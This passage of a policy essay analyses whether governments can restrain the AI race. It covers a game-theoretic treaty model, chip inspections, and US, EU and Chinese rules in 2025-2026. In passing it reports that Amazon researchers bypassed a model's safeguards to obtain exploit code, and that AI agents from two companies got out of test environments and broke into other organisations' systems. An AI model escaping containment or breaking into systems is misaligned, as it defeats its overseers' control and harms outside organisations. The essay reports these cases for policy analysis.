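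But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later moves faster. The time available to discover it falls to 8.6 months if it starts a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. Inspections therefore have to become more intensive, and in Gan's example they reduce each country's payoff by 27m. Neither country will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that rate, inspectors need 6.9 months to reach a 32 percent chance of discovery. After 18.9 months of the pause, the time available falls below 6.9 months, and each country would lose more from the necessary inspections than it gains from cooperating.

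Halving the cost of inspections extends this limit to at least 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the two countries also commit to equal safety research, the limit is 25.5 months. Closer rivals have less time. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so the agreement could not begin unless inspections were cheaper.

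Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The shrinking time for discovery is a more general problem, because it comes from the growing stock of chips. A treaty that also limited new chips could slow it.

Security officials may find a 32 percent chance of discovery alarmingly low even if it is enough to deter cheating, because a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of succeeding. Cutting that chance to 10 percent would take a discovery rate of 0.19 a month even at the start, more than three times the rate either country in Gan's example would pay for.

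### Retaliation when the prize is final

Two companies that race repeatedly can deter each other if they value the next round at least a third as much as the present one. States could do the same, but only if the victim of a breach can still retaliate, which is less likely when the prize is decisive.

Suppose a breach has a chance z of settling the race for good, which gives the winner 4 in every later round. Otherwise the rival retaliates and both sides get 1 in each later round. With the other payoffs as in the original table, holding back is the better choice only if d, the value of the next round relative to the current one, is at least 1/(3(1 − z)). This threshold is 0.33 if a breach never settles the race and 0.67 if it does so half the time. If z is two thirds or more, breaching is the better choice however patient a side is.

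A threat can also fail because it is too dangerous to carry out, so greater danger can leave states without a credible punishment even as it gives them more reason to agree. The agreement in Gan's main example assumes fairly mild risks. If a new race carried the 80 percent chance of catastrophe from the takeoff model, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching the follower cheating, and the follower could cheat without fear. About six months of safety research would make a race survivable enough for the threat to be credible, but at the original cost of inspections the agreement would hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

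It is uncertain how lasting the winner's advantage would be. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader. But the leader would still complete the takeoff first after restarting on schedule at month 36, because the follower would have nobody left to copy once it was ahead. Cheating would win the race only if a temporary lead were enough, perhaps because it allowed a crippling cyberattack.

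States can also retaliate outside AI. In 2025, during a trade dispute with America, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need. Later that year each side suspended some of its measures, though no higher authority could force them to. Such threats could deter a state from breaking an agreement to restrain AI development, as long as neither side had won the race.

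### Finding and watching the chips

A state needs evidence of a violation before it can retaliate. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025, most of that evidence would come from chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones. America and China would lead the treaty's executive council, and each could use its own intelligence services to check on the other.

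The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would cover models well below today's frontier.

Governments would first have to find existing chips, using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. New chips would be easier to track because few factories can make them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips and check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some inspections.

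The limit of 16 chips makes a banned run difficult to carry out. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about two to four years to perform 10^24 operations, depending on the numerical precision. They could perform 10^22 in a week or two, so a small hidden cluster could evade the approval rule much more easily than the ban.

Better algorithms would erode these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could do what once took 432. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable or easier to train. Inspectors would interview researchers to check compliance. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

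They concede that many problems remain besides the lack of political will. Inspectors might miss a secret state project. Remote checks on chips were at an early stage. A new method that needed far less computing power could defeat the system with little warning. The treaty would also leave existing chips in use, so a country that quit could start training quickly. If governments destroyed the chips and factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but the world would lose the safe uses of AI that the treaty is meant to keep.

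If a country broke the treaty, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its AI development directly. That might deter cheating, but it brings back the risk of war that Katzke and Futerman fear from an open race.

Inspections also carry a security risk, which Gan leaves out of the calculation. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to reassure a rival can also endanger the country that opens up. A list of data centres would help inspectors, but it would also help anyone who wanted to bomb the centres.

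*The Closing Window* (2026) nevertheless recommends that America and China start by telling each other where their major data centres are and how capable their internal models have become. This could build trust and warn both governments when a dangerous model is near. But the result from Armstrong and colleagues suggests that two close rivals may race harder if they learn each other's capabilities before accepting any limit.

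### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise set neither country back in the race to build better models, and it included no inspections.

China publicly favours international rules. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and the government published a plan that gave the United Nations a central role. Neither proposal would limit how fast Chinese companies develop AI. American sceptics can therefore argue that China gives up little by making them, though an American refusal to negotiate makes it harder to find out whether China would accept such limits.

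Tentative contacts about a hotline for AI incidents took place in September 2026. On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi. The new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies followed in November.

Because Trump has dismissed the danger, his refusal is weak evidence about whether states can hold each other to an agreement. The third premise, that nobody can make a rival hold back, would be properly tested only if both governments wanted a limit and then tried to agree on inspections.

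## Whether governments enforce limits on their own AI developers

If the dependence claim is right, governments will refuse, weaken or repeal limits on their own AI developers as long as foreign developers are free to race. No treaty restrained frontier developers in 2025 or 2026, so those two years are a reasonable test of the claim. Governments adopted rules and sometimes enforced them, but none of the rules below limits how fast a company may develop its models.

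| Rule | Who has to comply | How breaches come to light | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US review before release, June 2026 | Nobody, since companies volunteer | Government tests | None |
| US export controls, June 2026 | Anthropic | A report by Amazon researchers | Fines, and prison for wilful breaches |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Companies that train the largest models | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
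| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same companies | Published safety plans, incident reports | Up to $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Suppliers of general-purpose models in the EU | Requests for documents, tests of models | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the market |
| China's generative AI measures, since August 2023 | Suppliers of such services to the Chinese public | Registration before launch, inspections | Suspension of the service |

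### A review that companies can decline

President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The review he created on 2 June 2026 closely resembles the one he abolished, as PPC Land (2026) points out, except that companies may decline it.

Trump cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because he disliked the order's text. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes him as not wanting "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China. This is the clearest American case of a president delaying a rule for fear of a foreign rival. But a voluntary review would barely reduce a country's lead, since any company that feared falling behind could skip it. Trump also signed a version less than two weeks later,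 though nothing had changed in China. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, the final text cut the review to 30 days and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Fear of China seems to have weakened the review without preventing it.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs agencies to write a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. A model that could automate AI research or help design a pathogen would not be reviewed if it were bad at hacking.

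Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told O'Brien that giving the NSA director so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was quarrelling with, such as Anthropic. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government acted against Anthropic, but under a different law.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both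 models off for everyone.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. David Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could also find them.

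Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and that all of them could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic is an interested party, but anyone with access to those models could check the results. The government had a reasonable case for acting before anyone had checked the other models. Amazon had money in Anthropic and little reason to invent a problem, and a false alarm would cost some weeks of sales, whereas ignoring a real problem could do far more damage.

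The order worked as enforcement. The company had reportedly refused a request, but it complied with the legal order within hours. Over the next two weeks it trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and it promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. Commerce allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal.

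China was free to race throughout, but concern about China also formed part of the legal case for the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied partly on a rule about exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. A government can fear that a rival will use its companies' models as well as that the rival will overtake them, and the dependence claim accounts only for the second fear. The fear of misuse gives a government a reason to restrict its own companies' releases, whatever the rival does, but no reason to slow their internal research, because foreign spies can't use a model that never leaves the company.

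The legal basis was weak. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, mainly questions whether answering a prompt "releases" a model, because the user never sees its weights or source code. The export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in America the runnable version of a program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. The next company to receive such an order might go to court instead of complying.

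If Anthropic's tests are right, Commerce's order also penalised one company for a weakness that its rivals shared. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. Like Ostrom's herders, an AI company has little reason to take more care if doing so doesn't make a penalty less likely. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic still supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to write the procedure into law.

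### GPT-5.6 and an unpublished rulebook

In late June the White House then asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, its new flagship, and OpenAI agreed. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the first users were about 20 companies the government had approved. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. A White House official denied having cleared it, saying "No such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

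Thirteen days would be 5 to 11 percent of a lead of 4 to 8 months. But the delay probably shortened the lead by much less, because OpenAI's researchers could keep using the model while customers waited.

No law obliged OpenAI to wait. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the company had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, and that the threat made the review voluntary in name only. This is plausible, although OpenAI also had its own reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the result "a backdoor licensing regime" (quoted in Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). Such a threat can raise the expected penalty without any statute, but companies have to guess what the government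 will punish.

The White House decided not to publish the framework that officials presented to leading AI companies on 4 August, though doing so could have removed the guesswork. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of its contents from people familiar with it and other reports. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, but a source said that officials had not clearly defined either term. Open-weight models seem to be exempt. If so, a company could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, even though that release, unlike other kinds, can't be undone.

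While the government reviews a model, the company's own staff would reportedly have limited access to it, which comes close to a speed limit. If researchers could not use the model at all during the 30-day review, the review would work like a short version of Amodei's waiting period. A company whose new model would make research 20 percent faster would lose 5 days, and one whose model would triple the speed of research would lose 20. The actual loss is probably smaller, because officials told companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch, and researchers may have been using them for months by then. A company can also decline the review.

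On the day of the August meeting, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats wrote to the administration about its opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Secrecy makes it hard for rival companies to know whether officials treat them all alike. It also prevents the rule from signaling American restraint to China, so China can't respond to it.

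### Bills that stalled

By September 2026 members of Congress had written several bills that would make some of this mandatory:

- Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would make the largest developers publish safety plans, report critical incidents and undergo outside audits twice a year.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers that include loss of control.
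- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.
- A draft under negotiation in the Senate would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The June draft of the Obernolte–Trahan bill included fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). A company fined the maximum every day for a year would owe $365 million, less than 0.04 percent of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May. A company might accept an audit to avoid a fine of that size, but it would not give up the lead in a race for the whole market.

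Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found in mid-September that no bill had enough support. Speaker Johnson said Congress could not impose a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China". But the four proposals above would test, audit or switch off models, and none is a moratorium. Senators described more ordinary obstacles. John Barrasso, the Republican whip, said there was little time before the midterm elections. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was unsure whether he could get a bipartisan agreement. Fear of China explains the refusal to consider a pause much better than it explains the failure of these milder bills.

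On 29 September, the day AI companies signed their voluntary accord at the White House, Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would make safety reviews mandatory. He sought unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The attempt therefore doesn't show how many senators would have voted for the bill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that broader talks between the parties had also stalled by then.

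The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced development, and create a federal department for AI. It has not become law. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which is close to the part of development that Amodei wants to slow.

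### State laws and attempts to override them

California and New York acted while Congress did not. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers, which can help with detection because an employee may know about an unreleased model that no outside inspector has seen.

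New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. The legislature had passed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down to $3 million after heavy industry lobbying.

A state government isn't responsible for national defence, so it may place little value on a national lead over China. It has more reason to worry that companies will move to another state. California, home to most of the leading American developers, passed its law anyway, probably because disclosure is so small a burden on developers. OpenAI now supports both laws. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls the company's strategy "reverse federalism", in which states agree on common rules that Congress can later adopt nationwide.

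The federal government has tried harder to remove state rules than to write its own. In the summer of 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and some argued that a patchwork of rules would help China. The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1. That December Trump signed an order describing a race with adversaries for AI supremacy and directing federal agencies to challenge state laws. According to Pillsbury (2026), the Justice Department then joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The Obernolte–Trahan bill would override state laws on model development for three years.

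Here the federal government did cite foreign competition as a reason to weaken rules. But its campaign had mixed results, and the first law it targeted in court was about discrimination, which has little to do with how fast a company builds frontier models.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives regulators more power than any American law does. Since August 2025, companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU have had to document those models and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model has to test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict the model's availability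 on the European market or withdraw it. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion, more than a thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

The Commission's first big cases may be against Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which have disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research. If they are right, even the strongest law of its kind doesn't apply to models that companies have built but not yet released.

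Because both companies are American, these cases won't show whether the EU would restrain developers of its own. The EU has little to lose by regulating the frontier, since its best-known developer, the French company Mistral, is not among the leaders. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy behaved much as the dependence claim predicts when they tried to replace binding duties for general-purpose models with self-regulation, partly to protect Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha. Other governments and the European Parliament resisted, and most of the duties became law.

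Competition has weakened other parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months, as part of a programme to make European companies more competitive. The proposal would mostly help European businesses that use AI. It left the duties of frontier developers, which fall mainly on American companies, largely unchanged.

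### China

China regulates its developers more tightly than America does, but for different purposes. Its interim measures on generative AI cover services offered to the Chinese public. If a service could influence public opinion, the company has to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. In practice this gives the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, a veto over new chatbots. A technical standard calls for companies to test their models on at least 2,000 questions. The models have to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions the authorities think no chatbot should answer.

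China actively enforces its AI rules. In a campaign that began in April 2025, the regulator took action against more than 3,500 AI products within about two months. Most of its work concerns political content, fraud, pornography and unlabelled AI images. The measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so they don't prevent a company from training a model of any size and using it to build the next one.

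The measures became milder before they took effect. A draft from April 2023 would have required generated content to be "true and accurate", but the final version required companies only to take effective steps towards accuracy. It also added the exemption for research. ChatGPT had appeared a few months before the draft, and fear of falling behind America was probably one reason for the changes, though complaints from Chinese companies and lawyers may have been enough to bring them about.

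Beijing has nevertheless held its own developers back for a purpose other than safety. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The aim was to build up Chinese chipmakers. Chinese developers were already short of computing power, and their American rivals were free to race. A government can therefore slow its own developers without asking its rival for anything, if it cares enough about what it gets in return. But Beijing expected the sacrifice to make China stronger later, and a safety limit might never make up for the lost speed in that way.

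### When the enforcer is also a customer

Adding a penalty solves the companies' dilemma only if the government enforcing it wants restraint. A government that buys AI for its armed forces may want the opposite. In February 2026, for example, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which R Street says it had never done to an American company. EFF, a digital rights group, argued in court that this was unconstitutional retaliation, and a judge issued a preliminary injunction against the sanctions. EFF estimated that the sanctions could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

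The Pentagon was punishing a limit on how customers use a model, which is different from a limit on how fast a company builds one, but a company deals with the same government on both. In the original payoff table, a company holds back only if the expected penalty for racing exceeds the expected penalty for holding back by more than 1. If racing brings 1.5 in fines, and holding back brings 1 in lost contracts and official hostility, the difference is only 0.5 and the company races.

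The dispute also made it harder to judge the June export controls. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated them as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic. Nobody outside the government can be sure how much of the decision to impose them was about safety. Trump signed another memorandum in June directing military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, so the pressure on companies to supply them will probably grow.

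The government depends on the industry in other ways. Rozenshtein thought both sides wanted a quick end to the June dispute, the government because a long ban could shake confidence in American AI companies. The administration was also trying to sell American AI abroad. Dean Ball, a former administration adviser, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that cutting off foreign users so abruptly showed the strategy behind its export programme no longer mattered to decision makers. But the companies depend on the government too. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) points out that Anthropic relied on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which open hostility from Washington could have disrupted.

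Political money is another reason for doubt. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors linked to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped start Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. The donations give politicians on both sides a reason to listen to companies they are supposed to regulate, though they don't prove that anyone bought a vote.

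These conflicts are serious but not unusual. Governments buy weapons from companies they audit and borrow from banks they supervise. They manage this by separating buyers from inspectors and by letting courts review decisions. The American system for AI lacks most of these protections. The Defense Department's NSA decides which models count as covered, and the framework is secret. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. Trahan wants a civilian agency in charge. Either change would make enforcement more credible, whatever China did.

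### What happened without a foreign counterpart

California, New York and the EU adopted binding rules while foreign developers were free to build AI as fast as they could, and the US government took a leading model off the market. The claim that a government can't adopt a rule unless others do too is therefore still plausible only for limits on the speed of development, which no government imposed for safety reasons. Fear of rivals is only one possible explanation for the lack of such limits. Trump dismissed the danger, and China's government has shown more interest in what chatbots say than in how fast companies build them.

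It is less clear whether national rules achieve anything. The June withdrawal led to a better filter and closer government testing, but if Anthropic is right about the reported flaw, it did little to make the public safer. The 13 days of limits on GPT-5.6 gave CAISI time to run more tests. Neither action gave safety researchers more time before the next generation of models, the benefit Amodei and Gan expect from a slowdown.

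The American government lifted its two restrictions within three weeks, once it was satisfied with the companies' changes and tests, and no Chinese company had caught up by then. Trump's revocation of Biden's order and the European delay better fit the claim that rules give way to competition, since both came with arguments about competitiveness. California's law has been in force for less than a year, so its survival isn't yet strong evidence either way.

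The hardest case, which has not yet arisen, would be one in which government testers found a model too dangerous for its developer to use even internally, but stopping that use would let a Chinese company catch up within months. Neither the June order nor any of the state laws gives an official clear authority to stop internal use.
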